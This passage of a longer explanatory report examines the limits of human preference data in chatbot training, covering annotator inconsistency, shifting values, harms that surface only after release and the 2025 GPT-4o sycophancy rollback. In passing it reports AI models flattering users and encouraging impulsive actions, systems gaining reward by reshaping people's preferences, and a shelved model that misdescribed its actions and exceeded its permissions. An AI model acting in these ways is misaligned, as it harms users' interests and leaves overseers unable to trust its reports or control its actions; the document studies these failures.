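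The wording of the reactor prompts seems to have moved people in one direction, and adding annotators wouldn't correct that. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. One reactor prompt asked for steps that ignored alarms, and the other asked for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Some readers might reasonably consider one request more reckless than the other.

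### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure consistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent annotators, those with ratios below the median, gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than the rest.

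This measure is different from asking someone the same question twice. The privacy theme could include both a harmless question about where a chief executive went to college and a request for a schoolchild's home address. Someone who rated them 5 and 95 would have a high ratio, but might be a more careful judge than someone who rated them alike.

The researchers also don't show how the counts in their appendix lead to 18.6%. They divided the annotators at the median for consistency and took majority votes from random samples of five. Verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The researchers didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question how doing so would affect performance.

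Filtering out inconsistent people also changes whose judgements count. Those who remain are stricter about harm, but consistency alone doesn't make them right. A developer couldn't easily screen for consistency when hiring, because age, education, politics and the psychological measures in the data were poor predictors of it.

Planned repeats would be a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5% to 8% of the items twice, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task at $0.50 per judgement would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats should identify people who answer at random, but not someone who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else.

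### The same kidney patients, days apart

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, planned from the start to repeat questions. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink.

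Each session contained 60 choices, and people could take part in up to five sessions over a period of up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the facts and patients reordered so that people would not recognise the repeats. In the easiest two of these six, seven facts favoured one patient and one fact favoured the other, while in the hardest two, four facts favoured each patient.

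Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. On average, these 404 departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was harder. That is well below the 34% to 38% expected from someone who tossed a coin each time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain most of the changes, since people who spent longer on the choices were slightly less steady. People were also less steady when their other answers implied that two patients were nearly tied, and when they took more of the facts into account.

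Even this much instability can look like disagreement between people. If two annotators had identical preferences but each chose against them at random 10% of the time, they would disagree on 18% of comparisons. InstructGPT's annotators disagreed on about 27%. OpenAI did not report how often annotators contradicted their own earlier choices, so some of that disagreement may have been between annotators with the same preferences.

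Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in people's priorities. They fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, then compared each person's models on 10,000 new pairs of patients. The models' predictions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. When the researchers split people at the median for each kind of stability, 147 people were relatively stable in both their answers and their priorities, and 153 were relatively stable in neither.

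When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher on average for the 153 unstable people than for the other 147. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since people who answer the same question differently are harder to predict. The researchers also trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the 153, errors became significantly more common as time passed after training on session one, three or four, and the result for session two fell just short of significance. Random answering at a constant rate would not explain this trend, because it would make these people equally hard to predict in every later session.

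### Why choices alone can't explain a change

These changes don't necessarily reflect a change in anyone's moral views. Someone who considers all eight facts in the first session and mainly waiting time in the fifth may have decided that waiting time is what matters, or may be tired of reading. Keswani and colleagues found this kind of simplification among the people with steadier answers and could not tell which explanation was right. A developer should prefer the early choices if people were tired, but the later ones if they were working out what they believed.

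Random answers can look like a change of mind. Suppose someone picks one patient in the first two sessions and the other in the last three. Eight of the 32 possible results of five coin tosses contain exactly one switch, so a person who answered at random would switch exactly once a quarter of the time. With more repeats, the researchers could rule out chance, but they still couldn't distinguish reflection from fatigue, because both can lead a person to ignore the same facts and make the same choices.

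Keswani and colleagues therefore suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, and pointing out inconsistencies to them. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but a developer can check a stated reason against later choices. For example, someone who now thinks that waiting time should come first ought to apply that rule to patients they haven't seen before.

The study lasted two weeks at most, so it couldn't measure how moral views change over years. Its participants were laypeople choosing between imaginary patients, and people's preferences may be more or less stable when they compare chatbots' replies.

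### When annotators shift together

Pooling many judgements removes errors that point in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to stressful or distressing material at work could push annotators' preferences between replies in the same direction. They call this rater-state bias.

Suppose rested annotators prefer a measured reply to an intensely comforting one 60% of the time, but annotators under strain prefer it only 40% of the time. If they make 70% of their judgements under strain, the measured reply wins 46% of comparisons, and the reward model gives the comforting reply the higher score. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same workplace would only make the developer more certain of this result. Having annotators judge the same comparisons again could also miss the problem, because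 an annotator who is under strain both times may answer consistently.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and propose a plan to test it. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who label harmful content. There is much less about people who compare chatbots' replies, though the same workers may do both jobs. Preference datasets usually don't record the details an investigation would need, such as how long someone had been working and what they had just read.

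### Giving older comparisons less weight

Where preferences really have changed, a developer can train mainly on recent ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, by multiplying the loss for each comparison by a discount:

loss = −γ^k × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The exponent k is the number of periods by which a comparison is older than the latest ones, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With monthly periods and γ = 0.95, a comparison from a year earlier gets 0.54 times the weight of a new one, and a comparison from two years earlier gets 0.29 times the weight. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

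The choice of the discount factor γ can change which reply the model learns to prefer. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons a month between a formal and a casual reply. Annotators choose the formal reply 60% of the time for twelve months, then 30% of the time for the next three. If every month counts equally, the formal reply wins overall with 54%. At γ = 0.95 it still wins, with 52%. At γ = 0.8 the casual reply wins with 55%, but the weights then add up to less than five months of data. A lower γ picks up a change sooner but makes the model more sensitive to chance variation in the latest comparisons.

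Son and colleagues tested the method on artificial changes in preference, using a small Llama 2 model. In one experiment, answers to survey questions moved gradually over 100 time steps from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The discounted method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other experiments, they switched abruptly from one source of preferences to another. The discounted method's advantage reached 20 percentage points when most preferences reversed and the switch came late. When preferences did not change, the two methods performed equally well.

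The time steps did not represent months or years, so a developer can't use these results to decide how quickly to discount real comparisons. In some of the experiments with an abrupt switch, the researchers calculated γ from the time of the switch, which a developer would not normally know.

Discounting also assumes that a newer preference is a better guide. This is reasonable if annotators have reconsidered, but if they are exhausted, the method gives their worst judgements the most weight. If the developer hired different annotators after the twelfth month, the drop from 60% to 30% might reflect a difference between the two groups rather than anyone changing their mind.

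### Keeping the components and adding new people

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a way to follow changing values without retraining the language model. The developer first uses a large set of comparisons to learn a few shared reward components, which score an answer on different qualities. Each annotator has a weight for each component, and their score for an answer is the weighted sum of the component scores.

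In Freedman's demonstration, the components are six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Suppose an answer rates 2 on authority, −1 on equality and 0 on the rest. Someone with a weight of 1.2 on authority and −1 on equality would score it 3.4. Someone with a weight of −0.4 on authority and 1.2 on equality would score it −2.

When a user asks a question, the language model drafts several answers. A jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Later, the developer recruits new people, asks them some of the original questions and fits weights only for them. The components and the earlier participants' weights stay the same, though the developer can drop earlier participants from the jury after a set number of rounds. Research that Freedman cites suggests ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's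 weights.

Nobody has comparisons from the future, so Freedman simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, choosing the typical weights for each century by hand. The sixteenth-century majority, for example, strongly valued authority and purity and opposed equality. The estimated weights ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the true weights 86% to 91% of the time. Juries from different centuries usually chose different answers.

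These results suggest that the procedure can recover values that Freedman put into it, but they are not evidence about how values changed in history. On a question about witchcraft, the simulated twentieth-century jury chose the same answer as the sixteenth-century jury.

Freedman also calculates how much error a jury can add by including people from earlier rounds. If a population's values move by at most δ in each round and the jury includes people from the last ω rounds, the added error is at most (ω − 1)δ/2, or 5.5δ for 12 rounds. A jury from the latest round alone avoids this added error, but it is smaller and so may represent the population less well.

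This limit covers only values that the original components can express. If people came to care about something that no component measures, new weights would not capture it. The language model also has to produce an answer that people with new values would choose, but Zhang and colleagues found that a model's answers tend to cover a narrow range of values.

### When a system can change what people want

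Carroll and colleagues argued in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that following people's preferences becomes risky if the system can influence those preferences. A system rewarded for satisfying people can also earn reward by moving them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, even if nobody designed it to do so.

Suppose a chatbot writes someone's news summaries. At first, the reader's satisfaction is 0.6 for a month of balanced summaries and 0.4 for a month of angry ones. After three months of angry summaries, the reader's preferences have changed, and satisfaction is 0.9 for another angry month and 0.3 for a balanced one. Over a year, balanced summaries total 12 × 0.6 = 7.2, and angry ones total 3 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.3. A system that maximises satisfaction over the year will therefore choose the angry summaries, although the reader would not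 have picked them at the start.

A system optimized only for the current month would choose balanced summaries, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Basic RLHF is closer to this case. The annotators finish their comparisons before tuning begins, and the reward model scores one answer at a time, so the language model can't gain by changing what annotators will want next month. A persuasive answer can still change an annotator's mind as they read it, and RLHF will reward that answer if the annotator then prefers it. The incentive to change preferences is stronger when developers reward a model for its effect on the same users over weeks or months, or retrain it repeatedly on their feedback.

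Some influence on annotators' preferences may be unavoidable. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes research in which people came to like an option more because they had chosen it, mostly when their original preference was weak. This complicates the repeat tests described above. If an annotator with no opinion picks an answer, comes to like it and picks it again a week later, the test will show a stable preference, even though the first question helped create it.

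### Which changes are legitimate?

Helping someone want different things is often good. A student might at first get a value of 0.6 from a chatbot that supplies answers and 0.4 from a tutor chatbot that makes them work through problems. After three months with the tutor, they might get 0.9 from it and 0.3 from the one that supplies answers. The numbers are the same as for the news reader, but most people would approve of the tutor and object to the angry summaries.

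A developer who judged a year of each by the person's original preferences would reject both, because each would score 4.8 (12 × 0.4) against the alternative's 7.2. A developer who used the final preferences would accept both, by 10.8 to 3.6. Son and colleagues recognise that their own method involves such a choice. It gives priority to preferences at the time of training, then serves later users according to those past preferences.

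Telling the cases apart requires knowing how the change came about. The student may have asked for a demanding tutor and can stop at any time, while the reader may never have noticed that the summaries were getting angrier. Kanwal and Tran propose that AI systems should influence people only in ways that leave their values coherent, rest on good information, stay within limits on manipulation and preserve people's ability to act for themselves. They also propose that people should endorse the change on reflection. They note that societies already make similar distinctions. Schools and public-health campaigns deliberately shape what people want, and medical ethics distinguishes a patient's own wishes from wishes formed under coercion.

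These aims rule out plain deception but leave hard cases. The news reader may sincerely endorse their anger because the summaries have also changed how they think about politics. Asking them beforehand would avoid this, but people can't always judge a value before they acquire it. The student, for example, might not have been able to.

It is easier to determine whether a chatbot caused a change. A developer could randomly assign similar users to different versions and later ask them all the same questions. Any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce would be an effect of the chatbot. The developer would still have to decide whether that effect was acceptable.

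### Could AI hold values in place?

Freedman worries that AI systems could also stop values from changing, which writers on AI call value lock-in. In one thought experiment, the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, an early meeting on artificial intelligence, succeed in building AI, give it the values of their time and see it used as widely as chatbots are now. Freedman thinks such a system would have made the moral views of the 1950s a lasting constraint on later generations.

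Developers have so far replaced chatbots much faster than societies seem to change their values. DeepSeek released V4 a year after R1, and OpenAI went from InstructGPT to GPT-6 Astra in four years. The research on generations that Kanwal and Tran cite suggests that a society's values change over decades, largely as younger people replace older ones.

Freedman replies that collecting preferences and retraining are expensive, so developers may put off updating a model's values. This could be true of small developers. Large ones retrain anyway to make their models more capable, and the cost of human preference data is unlikely to stop them from collecting more.

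But a new model doesn't necessarily have new values. A developer can reuse old comparisons or carry a model specification over from one version to the next. The text a model first learns from also affects its values, as Christian and colleagues found with reward models, so new comparisons may not fully replace what a model learned earlier. And if people got some of their preferences from the last chatbot, the next one will learn those preferences even from new comparisons.

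Developers replace their models often, so a single system seems unlikely to freeze one generation's values. Some values could more plausibly persist because each model inherits data, rules and users from the one before. Developers could look for this by asking new annotators, including people who rarely use chatbots, the same questions every year. If regular users' answers moved towards the chatbot's and the other group's did not, the chatbot might be holding values in place, though the two groups could also differ in other ways.

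## Why do some harms appear only after release?

Even annotators with steady preferences can judge only the conversations that a developer shows them. Suppose a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 33,000 prompts, about as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model, has a 28% chance of including at least one that triggers the mistake (1 − 0.99999^33,000). For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 300,000 prompts. If the chatbot had 1.2 billion conversations a week, an illustrative figure for a popular chatbot, it would make the mistake about 12,000 times.

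Larger tests catch more faults but can still miss ones this rare. To evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. A random sample of that size has a 42% chance of containing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. If testers see no faults, they can be 95% confident only that faults occur less than about once in 18,000 tasks.

These calculations assume that the sample resembles later use, but training prompts are not a random sample of it. Suppose the mistake happens in 1 of every 1,000 questions about combining medicines, and such questions make up 1% of later conversations. If they make up only 0.1% of the training prompts, the chance that 33,000 prompts include one that triggers the mistake falls from 28% to 3%. Faults that nobody suspects are the hardest to find, because developers don't know to write prompts that target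 them. A developer who suspected this one could write 3,000 prompts about combining medicines, which would have a 95% chance of revealing it.

Annotators also have to recognise failures. If they notice only one in five, the number of prompts needed rises from 300,000 to 1.5 million. Some failures even please people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of weakening a person's control over their own beliefs or decisions had an above-average share of positive ratings. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. But if annotators prefer a harmful answer, collecting more comparisons will train the model to give it more often.

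Other harms occur outside the conversation. A comparison records only which answer someone preferred when they read it, so it can't capture how months of use affect that person, how the answer affects other people, or what happens when millions receive similar advice. It also can't cover uses that began after the developer collected the data.

### Effects of repeated use

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how people's reactions to a chatbot change over time. The researchers altered an open model from Meta to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the versions and asked them to talk to the chatbot for 5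 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. But over the month, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. People who had used the warm versions also wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more than the others did.

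In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had just one conversation with a chatbot. A month later, which version they had talked to made no detectable difference to their wish for AI companionship. An annotator's choice between two replies is much closer to this single conversation than to a month of use, so it would reflect the initial appeal of a warm chatbot but miss the attachment that came later.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence. About 23% of participants showed it. They estimated that one more person would develop the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate rose to one extra case for every 11 people when they compared emotional conversations with a warm version to political conversations with a cold one. The pattern is not a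 medical diagnosis, and the warm versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health over the month.

Developers can reduce the problem through what they ask annotators to judge. Participants rated the warm and cold versions of the chatbot about equally helpful, and the difference changed little over the month. Annotators who judged only helpfulness might therefore have given the developer little reason to make the chatbot warmer. But people don't always separate helpfulness from how an answer makes them feel.

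*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The researchers recruited 1,400 Americans and analysed data from 1,364. Some participants had no chatbot, while the others held 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The conversations were about personal situations in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

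At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, versus 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent about as much time with other people as before. The difference is small. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time. No user could detect an effect of this size in their own life, let alone when choosing between two replies. The researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, and they found no change in how well people felt understood by others.

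In another of their experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Training on these choices would reward a style that, over three weeks, left people slightly less satisfied with human company.

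Evidence about longer periods is weaker. Participants in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a four-week randomised study from 2025, became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. All of them used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could have caused these changes. Participants who spent longer talking to the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on chatbots at the end of the study.

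*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and again about a year later. It links sustained companionship with less human contact and, through that, lower well-being. However, only 439 of the 1,182 people answered the second survey. The researchers also did not assign anyone to use the service more or less, so people who were already withdrawing from others might have turned to chatbots as a result. The randomised trials are better evidence of cause but lasted only a few weeks, so harm over months is plausible but not well established.

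### People outside the conversation

When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, the annotator reads only that person's side and chooses the reply that seems better. The other person doesn't take part in the comparison, though the reply may determine whether they get an apology.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

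Half the participants who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in a conflict, compared with three-quarters of those who had received critical advice.

Some of this difference may have come from the critical advice. Cheng and colleagues did not test neutral replies because they found that people often took them as support. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with neutral ones in a further study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic group did not blame the other person more or consider their perspective less than the neutral group did. Neither team followed up the friends or relatives on the other side of these conflicts.

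*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also found less effect on what people did. In one study, 198 people wrote emails complaining about a wrong delivery or noisy neighbours, then revised them with feedback from one of four versions of a chatbot. The versions ranged from one that put accuracy first to one that agreed with almost everything. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. In a second study, 200 people discussed public policy, and which version they used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions.

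Both groups still rated the accuracy-first chatbot as less satisfying, although in a separate test it kept to correct answers 82% of the time when pressed to accept false claims, compared with 60% for the ordinary chatbot and 9% for the most sycophantic one. The lack of differences in people's behaviour is only modestly reassuring, because a study with about 50 people per version and one measurement each would miss an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction more than four times in five.

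A developer could ask annotators to consider the other person in a quarrel, and many would probably do it well. Their choices would then record a prediction about that person. To learn whether the prediction was right, someone would have to find out what happened after the user took the advice.

### Similar advice to millions of people

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot which day to visit a museum, and Tuesday is normally the quietest. Annotators will rightly prefer an answer that recommends Tuesday to one that recommends Saturday. But if everyone follows the advice, Tuesday becomes crowded. Comparing the two answers doesn't reveal this problem, because the advice is good for any one visitor and fails only when the chatbot gives it to thousands.

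Chatbots can also give similar personal advice, though the similarity is less obvious. Someone who consults a second chatbot may well get advice that leans the same way as the first, whereas a second friend might disagree. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several developers and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that every poster was, but the models supported the poster in 51% of cases. Kirk and colleagues found that models from many developers were also behaving more as if they wanted relationships with users. Scores for this behavior rose by about 1 point a year on a ten-point scale across 100 models from 2023 to 2025.

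Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects on individuals could add up across hundreds of millions of users. This is possible, but a trial that assigns individuals to chatbots can't fully test it. If chatbot users apologised less often and their friends came to expect fewer apologies, people in the comparison group would live among those friends too. The trial would measure only the difference between the two groups, so it would miss the change they shared. Research so far supports the claim that different models give similar advice in some respects, but it hasn't measured how that similarity affects a society.

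### Uses that appear later

People also use chatbots in ways their developers did not expect. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, its May 2025 account of a faulty GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen much less of a year earlier. This use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

By the time of Kirk and colleagues' trial, a third of their participants had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used products made for companionship. Testing only companion apps for emotional dependence would therefore have missed most of the people at risk.

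Developers can collect comparisons for a new use once they know about it, but by then people have already been using the chatbot that way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how several of these problems can combine. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. The April changes included better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data.

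One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Annotators compare answers, while a user rates a single one, which may be advice about their own life. OpenAI found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

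Changes that pass separate tests can still fail together. Suppose the rewards initially put an honest answer 0.25 ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.1. The honest answer still leads by 0.15 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.05 after all three. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and λ is 0.1, the tuned model would flatter the user 8% of the time at first, 18% after one change and 62% after all three. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part.

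Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the update. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

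OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. Its safety tests mostly covered high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health, and direct harm by malicious users. Research on emotional reliance was under way but was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and launched the update.

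| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the problem |
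| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed account |

According to that account, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It added that one default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

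### Faults in the feedback and faults in the decision

The feedback was at fault in both training and testing. In training, the thumbs-up reward measured whether users liked an answer when they read it, which is when flattery is most likely to succeed. The A/B test then used much the same evidence: thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, so the good result added little independent evidence that the update was good for users.

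The missing sycophancy test was a fault in the release process. OpenAI knew what to look for, since its model specification already discouraged sycophancy and researchers had published ways to measure it. The behavior was also common enough for a small test to detect. If a model supports the user in half the cases where readers agree that the user was wrong, a test of ten such cases has a 99.9% chance of catching it doing so at least once.

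OpenAI was also responsible for how it weighed the evidence it had. Willison (2025), in a post on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers. OpenAI could have investigated what the testers had noticed before launching, even though always treating a few people's sense that something is "slightly off" as a veto could delay almost any release. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests looked good.

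The sycophancy, then, could have come to light before release, though its consequences would have been harder to foresee. A test can show that a model encourages someone to act on anger, but it can't show whether that person will send an angry message, lose a friend or come back the next day for more encouragement.

### A model that OpenAI held back

Tests before release do stop some models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform without checking with the user.

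The model was better in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it abandoned tasks less often, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate why the new model was worse in these respects. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that the company also planned to train it further for use in later models.

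These faults suit testing before release because testers can observe them within a single task. Testers can list what the model is allowed to do, record what it does, and compare that record with what the model tells the user. They can also run the same tasks on the previous model. These tests require neither preference judgments nor months of waiting. If a model exceeded its permissions in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, a test with 54,000 tasks would contain about 54 examples.

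The same approach could find sycophancy, since a tester can ask for an opinion on a bad plan and see whether the model praises it. It could also find dangerous medical advice if the testers knew the correct answer. But it could not find emotional dependence, which involves a change in a person, or a general decline in apologies, which involves many people and those around them.

The Astra decision is also a little hard to interpret. News reports gave no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, a Senate hearing on such agents was due the same week, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Under less pressure, it might have reacted differently to the same results. Still, 17 months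 after releasing the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, OpenAI held back a more capable model because of how it behaved.

### What a trial before release could add

Developers could detect some slow effects before release. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three or four weeks, and a developer could run a similar trial on an unreleased model. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on social satisfaction, it would need about 400 people for each version. A company with hundreds of millions of users could manage that, but the delay would be harder to accept. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so a year-long trial would outlast most of the versions it was meant to test.

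Such a trial would also miss uses that had not yet appeared, particularly if the researchers chose the topics. And it would be too small to detect severe harms that affect few people. If a chatbot seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 of its regular users, a trial of 1,000 people would have about a 10% chance of including even one case, which the researchers could easily mistake for a coincidence. The same rate would mean 50,000 cases among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025.

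## How fast can a released model be corrected, and does faster feedback help?

When testing misses a fault, the harm depends partly on how long people use the model before the developer fixes it. In April 2025, OpenAI began restoring the earlier GPT-4o four days after it started releasing the flattering update. It could act quickly because the flattery was obvious and a better version already existed. OpenAI took months to correct how ChatGPT answered people in a mental health crisis.

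### Where the time goes

The delay has six parts. The harm has to develop, which takes moments for a wrong dose but weeks for emotional dependence. Someone has to notice it. The developer has to accept that its model is partly responsible and that the problem is worth fixing. Its staff then have to define a measure for telling a better model from a worse one, and change the model. Finally, the change has to reach users.

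Faster training shortens only one stage of a correction. Suppose a harm takes 28 days to develop and another 60 to be noticed. If the developer then spends 30 days accepting that the harm is real, 30 deciding how to measure it, 20 retraining the model and 7 releasing it, the whole correction takes 175 days. Cutting the retraining to five hours would still leave about 155.

A developer can also act before it can measure the problem, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt. This saves time but leaves the developer little way of knowing how well the change worked.

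### Five ways to correct a model

| Correction | Time to reach users | Who receives it | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours | Users of the developer's own app | The tendency the model learned, which may return in long or unusual conversations |
| Filter or router | Hours to weeks, depending on whether a detector exists | People whose messages the detector flags | Cases the detector misses, and the model behind it |
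| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Everyone on the faulty version | Faults that the older version shares |
| Re-tuning | Hours in an automated system, months for a newly recognised harm | Users of the new version | Older versions still in use, and any new faults the training adds |
| Withdrawal | As soon as the developer chooses | Users of the withdrawn service | Copies elsewhere, and the needs that people used the model to meet |

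In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that sent some messages in sensitive and emotional conversations to a different model. Responding to complaints from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI could therefore change the answers people received without retraining the model they had chosen.

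None of these corrections reverses what people have already done. If someone ended a friendship on a chatbot's advice, changing the system prompt doesn't restore the friendship, and that person may never learn that the developer considered the advice faulty.

### Copies that nobody can recall

All five corrections assume that the developer runs the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. A downloaded copy can run without a connection to the developer. The developer can publish a better version and remove the old one from its website, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have, and they can pass those copies on. A licence might forbid further use, but the developer would have to find the users to enforce it.

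Companies that run an open model for their own customers can still update it centrally, so a correction may reach many people, though it will not reach someone who prefers the faulty version. Owners of a copy can also remove the developer's safety training, deliberately or by accident. In an experiment described below, a few rounds of further training made a safety-trained Llama model from Meta encourage drug use and theft.

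Permanent copies have some benefits. Researchers can study a faulty model after its developer has lost interest, and people who rely on a model can keep using it when the company changes its plans.

### The re-tuning of October 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety work had not focused on personal advice. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that when GPT-5 launched that August, the company was still developing better tests for conversations about mental and emotional distress. On 2 September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out OpenAI's plans for the next 120 days, including routing for sensitive conversations and parental controls. OpenAI released a re-tuned default model on 3 October, five months after the May acknowledgement. The full delay was probably longer, though nobody can date the start of the harm precisely.

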